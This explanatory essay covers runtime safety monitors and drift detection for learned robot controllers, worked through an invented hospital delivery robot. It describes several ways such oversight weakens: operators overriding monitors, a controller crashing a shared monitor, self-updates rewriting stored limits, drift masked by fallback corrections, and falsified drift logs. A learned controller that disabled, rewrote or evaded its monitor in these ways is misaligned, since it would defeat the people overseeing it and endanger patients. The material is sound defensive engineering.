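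L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes because of how the robot is already moving, and the second is the change that the command u adds. The third, α, is an allowance that grows with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin h may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

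For the hospital robot, u is the acceleration. With a = 1.0 and α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ h/v − 1. If the robot is travelling at 1.0 metre per second and is 2.0 metres from a patient, h is 1.0, so the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it would have to brake at half strength at 1.5 metres and at full strength at 1.0 metre.

A safety filter slows the robot gradually, whereas a Simplex monitor lets it continue at full speed to the switching point and then brakes hard. The drawback of the filter is that the robot starts slowing earlier. When the robot is far from any limit, the filter leaves the proposed command unchanged. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) extends this property to robots with limited perception.

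### The argument in five premises

The case for a fixed boundary can be set out as follows.

1. Every command passes the monitor before it reaches the motors.
2. The learned controller cannot alter the monitor.
3. The monitor's measurements are right.
4. The fallback works from every permitted state.
5. The limits, and the calculations behind them, still fit the robot and the site.

If all five are true, the robot stays within its limits whatever the controller proposes.

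Suppose that the robot is in the safe set and the monitor correctly predicts where the next command leads. If the resulting state is in the safe set, the command goes ahead and the robot stays safe. If not, the fallback acts instead, and because it works from every permitted state, the robot still stays safe. The same reasoning applies to every later command. The proof assumes only that the controller proposes commands, so it still holds if a worse controller replaces the original.

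Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the controller. The Robotarium, a laboratory with a 12-by-14-foot arena of small wheeled robots, depends on this. Researchers elsewhere submit their own programs to drive the robots, and checking each one beforehand would take far too long. The operators instead treat every program as a black box and use a barrier filter to stop the robots from colliding. This is a harder test of the principle than gradual drift, because the laboratory gets a new controller with every experiment.

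The conclusion covers only the limits, so the robot's behaviour can still drift within them. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the controller. But the more serious doubt is whether the premises stay true for years in a working building.

### Does every command pass the monitor?

Designers sometimes deliberately leave ways around the monitor. F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off or interrupt its manoeuvre, and the system doesn't act during landing or refuelling. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more. They also cite a pilot who expected that pilots would probably turn it off after a single false intervention.

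A monitor that intervenes too often can undermine the first premise. If the hospital robot stops every time a curtain moves, the ward staff will ask for an override, and the boundary will not be enforced while they use it. The designers of Auto GCAS addressed this problem by measuring what pilots would tolerate. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers chose to have the system intervene with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, which they did not consider a nuisance.

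A hospital can wire its robot so that the motors accept commands only from the monitor, and can record any time in override as time when the boundary was not enforced. It also has to check that the monitor covers the right commands. If somebody puts a box of tablets in the linen cabinet, the robot breaks its rule on medicines without breaking any speed or distance limit. That rule needs its own monitor, perhaps on the cabinet door.

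### Can the learned controller alter the monitor?

If the controller and the monitor share a computer, the controller can disable the monitor by accident, for example by crashing the operating system. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware. They also suggest a time limit, so that if a controller gets stuck in a loop and sends nothing, the monitor proceeds with a default plan.

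If a robot updates its own software, an update could change the limit itself from 1.0 metre per second to 1.5. The limits and the monitor's code therefore have to be stored where the learning software cannot write to them.

The monitor and the learned controller can still communicate. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the monitor can report which constraint the controller's proposal broke and request another. It checks the new proposal as strictly as the first, and the fallback takes over if that one fails too. This lets the controller adapt to the limits without changing them. Information passed from learned software into the monitor is more dangerous, because it can make the monitor's measurements wrong.

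### Are the monitor's measurements right?

If the hospital robot's laser overstates distances by 0.2 metres, the monitor acts when the patient is actually 1.1 metres away, and the robot stops 0.4 metres from the patient. The 0.1-metre margin covers only half the error.

Some sensor failures are obvious enough for the monitor to detect. Auto GCAS checks the systems that supply its data and doesn't act if one of them has failed, since with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible in an aircraft with a conscious pilot, but it means that a sensor failure also removes the protection. A robot on wheels can usually do better by stopping.

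Engineers traditionally keep a monitor's measurements reliable by giving it simple sensing that they can analyse. Perception Simplex, an earlier system that Bansal and colleagues build on, uses a laser scanner and a geometric method with a known range. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. With invented values of 0.1 for k and 0.05 metres for b, it would be certain to detect anything at least 0.18 metres tall at a distance of 1.3 metres, which includes a standing patient but not a hand resting on the floor.

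But this method detects obstacles without identifying them. The hospital robot has to stay 0.5 metres from people, yet it routinely drives 0.1 metres from a wall. If its monitor enforced the 0.5-metre distance for every obstacle, the robot could never enter a lift. The monitor therefore has to distinguish people from walls, and the software that does this well is nearly always learned. Much of the recent research is about how to let a monitor use such software without losing the guarantee.

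#### Learned software that fails separately

Bansal and colleagues allow a monitor to use learned software if that software is independent of the function the monitor checks. In their self-driving example, the monitor guards against missed obstacles and uses a learned lane detector to judge whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. The monitor brakes for obstacles in that lane, releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest. The lane detector qualifies because it exchanges no information with the learned obstacle detector.

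They rule out learned software that supplies data to the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could mislead both the detector and the monitor. They also exclude software that uses the detector's output, which their analysis doesn't cover. By the same reasoning, the hospital robot's monitor couldn't use the controller's person detector, because a missed patient is the fault the monitor has to catch.

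The guarantee covers missed obstacles only while the lane detector is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that this limitation matters little, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. They calculate the risk of a dangerous action when both detectors fail, using three probabilities: that a lane fault causes a dangerous action directly (f₁), that a missed obstacle causes one (f₂), and that a lane fault misleads the monitor (f₃). The risk is f₁ with the old monitor, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new one, and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor.

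They describe the added risk as marginal, but whether it is depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. If these are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the risk is 10 per cent with the old monitor, 28 per cent with the new one and 46 per cent with no monitor. Drift makes a double failure more plausible. In their main tests, the two detectors are outputs of a single learned driving model, so one bad retraining could damage them both. The analysis also assumes that sensors work and that obstacles don't move towards the car, which is reasonable for a motorway but not for a hospital corridor.

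#### Allowing for errors in perception

Another approach is to measure how large the errors in learned perception are and allow for them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single estimate with a set of estimates. Engineers compare the perception software's estimates with the truth on calibration examples, then make the sets wide enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The monitor, or shield, allows an action only if it is safe for every estimate in the set. If the hospital robot's camera estimates that a patient is 1.5 metres away and the set runs from 1.2 to 1.8 metres, the robot brakes as if the patient were 1.2 metres away.

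The 95 per cent figure holds only if the calibration examples are exchangeable with what the robot meets at work, which roughly means that both come from the same mix of situations. New lighting or a more crowded ward can break this condition, and so can drift in the controller. If the controller starts passing people more closely, or using the dark corridor at night, the camera will produce views that were rare in the calibration examples, and the errors may be larger than the sets allow for. So when the monitor depends on this kind of statistical perception, the boundary may no longer hold if the controller drifts.

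Small risks also accumulate. For an ideal robot with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that if the shield tolerates a risk of λ at each step, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. If λ is one in a thousand and the robot makes ten decisions a second, this bound reaches 45 per cent after one minute. The actual risk may be lower, but keeping the bound below 1 per cent for an eight-hour shift would require a λ of about one in 29 million.

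#### Predicting what people will do

The braking calculation assumes that the patient stands still. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and in that time a patient shuffling towards it at 0.5 metres per second covers 0.6 metres. If the robot started braking 1.3 metres away, it would stop just as they touched. To allow for anybody approaching at up to 2 metres per second, it would have to start braking 3.6 metres away, so it would hardly move on a busy ward.

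*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies filters that avoid this excess caution by inferring what a person is likely to do. In its simulated example, a car encounters someone crossing the road who could be either a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who may reach 8. The car updates the probability of each type as it observes the person. When the probability of one type falls below 0.2, the filter stops allowing for that type's movements.

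The filter may rule out the true explanation, so Hu certifies it only for situations in which he expects the inference to be reliable, and only with high probability over a limited time. To certify it, engineers simulate many starting situations and count the failures. By the formula Hu uses, 299 runs without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of starting situations end unsafely. This is useful evidence, but it is much weaker than a proof that the robot will never break the limit, and it depends on real people behaving like the simulated ones.

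A monitor that uses learned perception therefore needs to detect when the conditions it relies on no longer hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends writing down the sensor quality, surroundings and response times that each learned component assumes. When one of these assumptions fails, the component should report its output as unknown or degraded instead of passing on a confident guess. The hospital robot could then slow down or stop.

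### Does the fallback work from every permitted state?

This premise is partly true by definition, because the safe set leaves out any state from which the fallback would fail. If the robot can't stop in time from a particular speed and distance, the monitor should never have let it get there. A weaker fallback makes the safe set smaller, but the argument still holds as long as the monitor uses the smaller set.

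The premise is harder to satisfy when a robot has several limits at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One monitoring system deals with the more urgent danger first, so it may steer the aircraft out of the permitted airspace to avoid the ground. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The hospital robot's task is easier because stopping usually satisfies both its speed and distance limits.

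A monitor can also run out of permitted actions. Scarbro and colleagues show that their shield can lead a robot into "stuck" states in which no action meets the risk threshold, even with perfect perception. They suggest ending autonomous control at that point, but this works only if the machine can shut down safely or somebody is available to take over.

Some fallbacks are themselves learned. The black-box design can tolerate this because it checks each plan before relying on it. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) addresses systems that switch to an unverified learned safety controller. It uses conformal prediction to measure how safely that controller performs, and sets the switching point accordingly. The resulting probability of staying safe is calculated for the fallback that the engineers tested, so they need to recalculate it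 if the fallback keeps learning.

### Do the limits still fit the robot and the site?

The safe set depends on values such as braking strength, which the basic design does not update. If worn brakes or a wet floor halve the hospital robot's deceleration to 0.5 m/s², even the extra 10-centimetre margin is not enough.

| What has changed | Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
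| Nothing | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.7 m | 0.6 m |
| Controller proposes 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s (capped) | 1.0 m/s² | 0.7 m | 0.6 m |
| Braking has halved | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 1.2 m | 0.1 m |
| Braking has halved and the robot slows down | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.8 m | 0.5 m |

With half its braking strength, the robot breaks the 0.5-metre limit by 40 centimetres even if its controller hasn't changed since approval. To meet the limit again, it would have to slow to 0.8 metres per second. The 10-centimetre margin can cover a loss of about a sixth of the braking strength, but only if the distance readings are perfect.

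The boundary therefore protects against drift in the controller, but not against changes that make the boundary's own assumptions false. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from that model.

The two kinds of drift can also be connected. Hobbs and colleagues note that a monitor that keeps switching abruptly between the controller and the fallback can wear out the machine's moving parts. A controller that drifts into constant conflict with the monitor could therefore wear down the brakes and weaken the boundary that depends on them. A filter that slows the robot gradually would reduce this effect.

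One remedy is to design for a range of conditions. Hobbs and colleagues describe a robust version of the barrier condition, which must hold for every disturbance within a stated range. If the hospital's engineers allow for braking anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s², the robot has to start braking 1.7 metres from the patient. It then keeps to the limit with worn brakes and stops one metre away with new ones. The robot is slower in a crowded corridor every day, although it may need the extra protection only occasionally. The protection also covers only braking within the stated range. At 0.4 m/s², the robot would stop only 0.25 metres from the patient.

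Another remedy is to measure the braking during routine stops. The approval could include a fixed rule that lowers the speed limit when the measured braking gets weaker and never raises it above 1.0 metre per second.

Neither remedy helps if 0.5 metres is the wrong distance. If the ward begins to admit patients who swing their crutches wide, a robot that stops 0.5 metres away may still trip them. The robot's sensors can't show that the limit is unsuitable, so somebody has to watch how patients cope.

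Brake wear can be measured, but the monitor's log may not reveal it. Each entry would show that the monitor detected a patient and ordered the robot to brake at 1.3 metres, as the certifier approved. Unless the log also included the final gap, it would not show that the robot had stopped 10 centimetres from the patient.

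## Drift inside the boundary and how it is detected

Worn brakes weaken a boundary. A learned controller can also make a robot more dangerous by triggering the boundary more often, even when the boundary works as designed.

Suppose testers found that the hospital robot passed people at an average distance of 1.2 metres, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.2 metres. If the distances follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the 0.5-metre limit lies 3.5 standard deviations below the average. Without a monitor, the robot would break the limit in about 0.023 per cent of passes. Over the following months, the controller learns to pass closer to people and the average falls to 0.9 metres, only two standard deviations above the limit.

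| | At approval | After the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Average passing distance | 1.2 m | 0.9 m |
| Passes that would break the 0.5 m limit | 0.023% | 2.3% |
| Demands on the fallback in 100,000 passes | 23 | 2,275 |
| Expected breaches if the fallback fails once in 1,000 demands | 0.02 | 2.3 |

The proof that a fixed boundary holds assumes that the fallback always works, but no real fallback is perfectly reliable. At 100 passes a day, the robot makes 100,000 passes in a little under three years. Over that time, the robot as certified would probably not breach the boundary, but the drifted robot has about a 90 per cent chance of breaching it at least once.

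The 23 is the least reliable figure in the table because it comes from the far tail of the distribution, and 1,000 test passes would probably not include any that close. If the robot sometimes hesitates in doorways, very close passes may have been more common from the start than the bell curve predicts, and the increase would then be less than a hundredfold.

The change would barely show in the hospital's safety record. With the fallback in place, the share of passes that respect the limit falls only from 99.99998 to 99.998 per cent. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a theory of how much supervision AI systems need, calls this effect masking. In his worked example, an agent gets 66.7 per cent of its tasks right and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors, so 90 per cent of the delivered work is correct. Judging the agent by the delivered work overrates it by 35 per cent. Azevedo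 proposes recording results both before and after correction. For the hospital robot, that means logging both the passes the controller proposes and the passes the robot makes, and tracking how often the monitor has to override the controller (the intervention rate).

### What a monitor can enforce

Could the hospital forbid the drift with a rule that the average passing distance must stay near 1.2 metres? Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before a violation. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. It must be possible to judge each run without looking at other runs. The monitor can't let a bad beginning pass on the chance that the run will improve, because the run might end there. Any violation must also show up after a finite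 number of steps.

The 0.5-metre limit meets these conditions. "Lunch eventually arrives" does not, because however late lunch is, it may still come. "Lunch arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the robot doesn't prevent the deadline from passing. Schneider makes the same point about access to a shared computer resource.

Averages raise a different difficulty, which Clarkson and Schneider describe in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A trace is the record of one run, and a trace property is a rule that each run passes or fails on its own. A hyperproperty is a rule about the whole set of runs. In one of their examples, a computer service must keep its mean response time under one second. This is a trace property if the limit applies to the mean within each run. It is not a trace property if the limit applies to the mean over all runs, because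 whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others are.

If each delivery counts as one run, the average passing distance is also a hyperproperty. About 7 per cent of the passes in the tests were closer than 0.9 metres, so a delivery with a pass at 0.9 metres was a normal part of the approved behaviour. It would be a symptom of drift only if all the other deliveries looked like it, so examining that delivery alone cannot show whether the robot has drifted.

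Neither of these results implies that a monitor can't detect drift. Schneider's monitors can remember past events. In his simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor has to remember whether the program has read one. Basin et al. (2012) likewise count access rules that depend on history among those his monitors can enforce. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as halt the program, can enforce some rules that his can't.

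The answer also depends on what counts as a run. If the run is the robot's whole working life, then "the average of the last 1,000 passes never falls below 1.1 metres" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite pass. The monitor needs to store only 1,000 numbers. An average over the robot's unlimited future is not a safety property, because later passes could always restore it.

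*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes a 300-step simulation of a software agent that chooses among six tools. The agent's actions were initially 75 per cent safe, 20 per cent borderline and 5 per cent risky, and this mix then drifted. None of the six tools was on the forbidden list, so the enforcement rules never triggered. The paper concludes that no rule-based system could tell the last 50 steps from the first 50. That is true of the rules in the simulation, which checked for forbidden tools and excessive delegation, but a rule that counted risky actions over 50 steps could detect the difference if the share of risky actions had grown enough.

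Other monitors compare many runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) gives algorithms for monitors that receive several runs in parallel or one after another. Rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that…" are hard to monitor because the run that would satisfy the rule may not have happened yet. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) reports that such rules generally can't be monitored without further knowledge of the system. An average over a fleet of ten robots is much easier to monitor, but the monitor needs the logs of all ten.

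Requiring every pass to be at least 1.2 metres would also keep the average from falling below 1.2, but the monitor would then reject half the passes that the certifier approved. Schneider warns about this drawback of enforcing a stricter rule than the one people want.

Even where a monitor can enforce a rule about an average, raising an alarm makes more sense than vetoing an action. The pass that takes the average below 1.1 metres may itself be at a harmless 1.05, and blocking it would not correct the controller. Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm is a statistical problem.

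### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Suppose the average passing distance falls by 0.01 metres a day, and the hospital wants an alarm when it has fallen by 0.2 metres. If the software compares each day's average with the certified average of 1.2 metres, the alarm comes on day 20.

If the monitor compares each day with the same day a week earlier, the difference reaches 0.07 metres on day 7 and stays there. By day 30, the average passing distance is 0.9 metres and the fallback has a hundred times its original workload. By day 70, the average passing distance is at the 0.5-metre limit, and the monitor still hasn't raised an alarm.

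Moving references are attractive because they adapt to harmless changes, such as a new shift pattern on the ward, but they adapt to harmful changes too. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports this effect in a group of small robots that estimate a proportion in their surroundings. The reference value kept including readings taken after the change, so it moved towards the new value and the test statistic stalled. *From Admission to Invariants* avoids this by comparing all later behaviour with a snapshot of the agent's first 50 steps.

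A fixed baseline also has a drawback. After a harmless permanent change, the alarm keeps sounding until somebody reassesses the robot and replaces the baseline. But this means that a person decides whether to accept the new behaviour.

### Adding up small differences

Waiting for the average to fall by 0.2 metres is slow. If daily averages are based on 100 independent passes, their standard deviation is only 0.02 metres, so a fall of 0.2 metres is ten standard deviations. An alarm set at a fall of 0.05 metres would go off around day 5, but an unchanged robot would also set it off by chance about once every five months.

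The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, reduces this problem by adding up small differences over many days. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on networks of AI agents, writes it like this:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − μ₀ − δ), with S₀ = 0

Z is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its baseline average and δ is an allowance for differences too small to matter. The running total S rises when a measurement exceeds the baseline by more than the allowance and otherwise falls, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h.

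The hospital is worried about distances that are too short, so Z can be the number of metres by which the day's average falls short of 1.2. Its baseline value μ₀ is then zero. With an allowance of 0.01 metres and a threshold of 0.10, and ignoring random variation, the drifting robot produces these totals:

| Day | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 m | 0.00 | 0.00 |
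| 2 | 0.02 m | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 m | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.04 m | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.05 m | 0.04 | 0.10 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on day 5 instead of day 20. The monitor would intervene 0.2 times on average in those five days, so the hospital would probably learn of the drift before the fallback had to act.

Without the floor at zero, a long run of passes by wide margins would push the total far below zero, and the robot could then drift for weeks before the total became positive.

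#### False alarms and delay

Engineers judge such a test by its average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and its detection delay, which is the time from a real change to the alarm. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) uses both to assess a test for groups of robots.

If the hospital robot's daily averages are normal and independent, the settings above give one false alarm about every two and a half years. Doubling the threshold to 0.20 delays the alarm from day 5 to day 7 but lengthens the interval between false alarms to nearly 400 years. Such a large reduction in false alarms for a small added delay is typical. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) explains that the time to a false alarm can be exponentially longer than the detection delay. *Sequential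 analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) reports that E. S. Page proposed the test and Gary Lorden later showed that, for a given bound on false alarms, it has the smallest worst-case average delay. Both papers are about quantum devices, but the same mathematics applies to the robot.

The figure of 400 years is not credible because the formula assumes that the daily averages are independent. A ward is busier on some days than others, and one patient with a wheelchair may affect every pass for a fortnight, so false alarms come much sooner than the formula predicts. One answer is to give different conditions their own thresholds. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for software that predicts the movements of traffic, and achieves shorter detection delays than a single global threshold, with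 the same or a lower rate of false alarms. The hospital could set separate thresholds for visiting hours and nights, although the testers would then need enough passes from each.

Lorden's result is also about abrupt changes, whereas drift is usually gradual. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) reports that, in tests on an artificial stream of images, its system detected a sudden change after an average of 15 steps and a slow one after 19. Recovery from the slow change also took longer, at 72 steps compared with 58. The paper attributes this mainly to the system ordering checks and repairs later when performance declines slowly.

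CUSUM still needs a fixed baseline. It would catch a loss of 0.01 metres a day even against a reference that is always one week old, because the constant difference of 0.07 metres soon adds up. But if the robot loses only 0.01 metres a week, the difference is no larger than the allowance, so the total never grows. Against the certified average, this slower drift sets off the alarm on day 19, when the robot has lost less than 0.03 metres.

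### Changes that leave the average alone

The robot can become erratic while the average stays at 1.2 metres. If the standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.3 metres, demands on the fallback rise from 23 to about 980 in 100,000 passes, but a CUSUM on the average has no shift to accumulate.

The Wasserstein distance between the old and new readings would reveal this change. Another common way to compare distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, use to detect drift in software agents:

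D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here q(x) is the share of baseline readings in category x, and p(x) is the share of recent readings. The divergence is zero when the shares match and grows as the recent readings become less typical of the baseline.

For the erratic robot, two categories are enough. In the tests, 68.3 per cent of passes were within 0.2 metres of the average and 31.7 per cent were outside that range. Now the shares are about 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, which gives a divergence of about 0.076. With 1,000 passes from an unchanged robot, chance alone would typically produce a value of about 0.0005.

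The KL divergence has no units, so it avoids adding metres to metres per second. But its value depends on how engineers choose the categories, and it becomes infinite if the robot does something it never did in the tests. It also ignores how far readings have moved between categories, which the Wasserstein distance measures.

The divergence also limits how quickly a test can detect a change. For an abrupt change, the best test takes roughly ln(γ)/D readings, where γ is the average run length and D is the divergence per reading. If the average passing distance suddenly drops by 0.1 metres, D is 0.125. With one false alarm per 100,000 passes, detection takes about 92 passes, or one day. A drop of 0.01 metres takes about 9,200 passes, or three months. Halving the shift quadruples the detection time, so no threshold will reveal very small changes quickly.

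There is some evidence from simulation that comparing distributions of actions gives earlier warning than counting violations. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI agents in finance, simulated behaviour that drifted over 300 steps among eight categories of action, one of them prohibited. One detector compared the observed mix of actions with the expected mix, and the other counted prohibited actions. Both had the same data and a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent. The first detector raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation.

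The simulation made this result likely, because the harmless actions always shifted before the prohibited ones increased. The paper therefore claims an advantage only when drift develops in that order. The hospital robot fits this pattern because its average falls before its close passes become common, but a robot that suddenly began carrying medicines would not fit it.

### How long the robot can run unattended

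Once the hospital knows how fast the robot is drifting, it can estimate when somebody next has to check it. Azevedo derives this estimate for AI systems that work without supervision:

time until intervention = remaining margin ÷ drift rate

For example, the hospital might decide that the average passing distance must not fall below 0.9 metres. The robot starts at 1.2 metres, so the margin is 0.3 metres. If the average falls by 0.01 metres a day, the margin is used up in 30 days.

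The formula assumes that drift continues at a constant rate. Random variation then makes the actual time earlier or later but doesn't change its average. If there is almost no drift, only random variation, the formula doesn't apply, and the typical time depends on the square of the margin.

Azevedo tested the formula in simulations built on the same assumptions. The time fell in proportion to the drift rate, as predicted, but the formula overestimated it by about 20 per cent. If the same error applied to the hospital robot, its 30 days would really be about 25.

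Accelerating drift is more dangerous. Marín and Chaudhary warn that a straight-line forecast overestimates the remaining time when a decline speeds up. If the hospital robot's daily loss starts at 0.01 metres and grows by 0.001 metres every day, the margin runs out after about 17 days.

The drift rate is an estimate. A straight line fitted to the robot's first five daily averages would have a standard error of about 0.006 metres a day, so the data would be consistent with anything from no drift to 0.022 metres a day. The remaining margin of 0.25 metres could run out in 11 days or never. After 20 days, the estimated time left would narrow to between 9 and 12 days, but two thirds of the margin would be gone. A cautious hospital would therefore schedule the next check by assuming the fastest drift consistent with the data. It would also measure the controller's proposals before the fallback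 corrects them, because the corrections make the margin look larger than it is.

### ARC-2's four layers of triggers

Someone has to decide which combinations of a robot's measurements justify which response. Eide and Holt call a deviation a behavioural spiral when it is large, growing quickly and visible in several subsystems at once. They point out that a rule that responded only to such spirals would miss a sudden, severe failure in one subsystem. *ARC-2* therefore has four layers.

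| Layer | Trigger | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard safety limits | a collision, too much force, or a sudden exit from the approved surroundings; any one is enough | immediate move to a safe state | there is no time for an assessment |
| Extreme single failure | one certified ability falls critically far below its baseline | narrower permission and a new evaluation | other abilities can't make up for it |
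| Spiral | size, speed and correlation all exceed their thresholds | restrictions in stages | decline across subsystems suggests a fault in the model or a mismatch with the surroundings |
| Composite score | a risk-weighted total of all the measurements gets too high | closer monitoring, more supervision or a smaller scope | false alarms will be common, so the response should be cheap |

Eide and Holt's example of a single failure is a robot that can no longer recognise people. That failure needs an immediate response even if everything else works perfectly.

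Their argument about false alarms depends on how rare real spirals are. Suppose one robot in 1,000 is in a spiral in any given week, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these cases but also goes off for 5 per cent of healthy robots. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would then be real. Suspending the robot at every alarm would be absurd, but an extra inspection might be worthwhile. Eide and Holt argue that changing the voting rule won't solve this problem. They would calibrate the composite score by its average run length, as with a CUSUM.

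If nobody has the data for that, they allow a provisional vote in which two of three signs are enough. The third sign is a yes-or-no check on whether at least two subsystems are out of range at once. This check replaces an ordinary vote for correlation, because correlation describes how a problem is spread, not how bad it is.

Three of the four layers would miss the drift from 1.2 to 0.9 metres, because the robot hasn't hit anybody, no ability has collapsed, and the change is slow and confined to one behaviour. Only the composite score could detect it, and combining measurements weakens the signal. If the score gives equal weight to eight independent measurements and only one has shifted, the shift is √8 times smaller relative to the noise than in that measurement alone, and detection takes about eight times as long. A hospital that cares about passing distance should therefore test it separately.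 *ARC-2* allows for this, because a separate rule requires re-evaluation after any confirmed, statistically significant departure from the baseline in a certified ability. It doesn't set thresholds for the layers, since Eide and Holt have no operating data to base them on.

### The worst confirmed reading

Eide and Holt base a robot's permission on its worst performance instead of its average, because an average can hide a failure. A robot that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once scored 0.20 in a particular setting poses a different risk from one that always scores 0.60.

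Taken literally, this rule would eventually disable every robot. The minimum can never rise, so the robot's permission can only shrink, and a single faulty reading can shrink it permanently. With enough readings, a faulty one is almost certain. If one reading in 1,000 is falsely low and the hospital takes one a day, the chance of at least one such reading within five years is about 84 per cent.

*ARC-2* guards against this by quarantining a low reading until it is confirmed. If faults are independent, the chance of two spurious readings in a row during the same five years is about 0.2 per cent. Recertification also resets the minimum, but the new tests must include every confirmed failure that led to it.

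The quarantine delays the response to real but rare failures. If the robot misjudges only patients on crutches, and the ward admits one a month, confirmation could take a month or more unless somebody investigates the first reading. Eide and Holt leave the length of the quarantine open for this reason. Repetition is also weak confirmation when the sensor itself has drifted, because a miscalibrated laser repeats the same error.

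## Responding to drift without loosening the boundary

When a hospital confirms that a robot has drifted, whether it can safely switch the robot off depends on what the robot is doing. Switching off a robot that delivers meals usually does no more than delay a meal. But if a robot is lifting a patient from bed to wheelchair when the alarm comes, switching it off could cause the injury that the alarm is meant to prevent.

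### Withdrawing permission and stopping

Eide and Holt use a transfer of this kind to argue that withdrawing a robot's permission for what it may do next is different from stopping the movement it is making now. Stopping also has risks, so somebody has to weigh them against the risks of carrying on.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, explains how they differ in practice. The last column of the table below applies them to the invented lifting robot.

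| Category | Power to the motors | Movement | Effect on a patient halfway out of bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cut at once | every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path | a jolt, perhaps into an awkward position |
| 1 | cut once the robot stands still | controlled, along the planned path | a smooth stop, but the robot can't lower the patient until the power returns |
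| 2 | stays on | controlled, and the robot then holds its position | a smooth stop, and the robot can still lower the patient |

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, says the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. Universal Robots uses category 2 for protective stops, whereas *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for shutdowns in dangerous situations. In *Definitions*, Schneider Electric also warns users to keep people away from a machine while it coasts to a halt, but this is impossible if the machine is carrying a person.

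In *ARC-2*, the robot normally goes through several other steps before it stops. For the lifting robot, they would be as follows.

1. The robot loses its full permission and switches to a fallback mode with narrower limits.
2. It slows down and keeps only the autonomy it needs to reach a safe position.
3. It continues the movement as far as that position, for example by lowering the patient back onto the bed.
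4. It asks a qualified person to take over, and reports its state and the reason for the alarm.
5. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
6. If it breaches a hard safety limit, such as the limit on force, it may have to make a category 0 stop immediately, whatever it is doing.

The permission to operate must state who is qualified to take over, how quickly they have to respond, and what the robot does if nobody is available. If the nearest trained nurse is three minutes away at night, the robot must be able to support a patient safely for that long. Eide and Holt set no times for the steps because the right times depend on the task.

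Step 3 is the hardest to guarantee because it relies on a robot that has just failed a check. If the alarm concerns the robot's grip, continuing the movement could be as dangerous as stopping. The hospital therefore needs a verified way to lower a patient from every point in the lift, one that does not depend on the ability that has failed. Step 6 brings back the original problem, because the robot may well be holding somebody when it exceeds its force limit. Eide and Holt write only that such a breach "may require" a category 0 stop, so the risk assessment for each task has to specify whether it does.

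The paper also leaves open whether the mechanism that withdraws permission is itself a safety function that needs a formal reliability rating. It probably is for the lifting robot, since a false signal could interrupt a lift. The paper warns that someone who falsifies the drift measurements could force dangerous stops or hide real drift.

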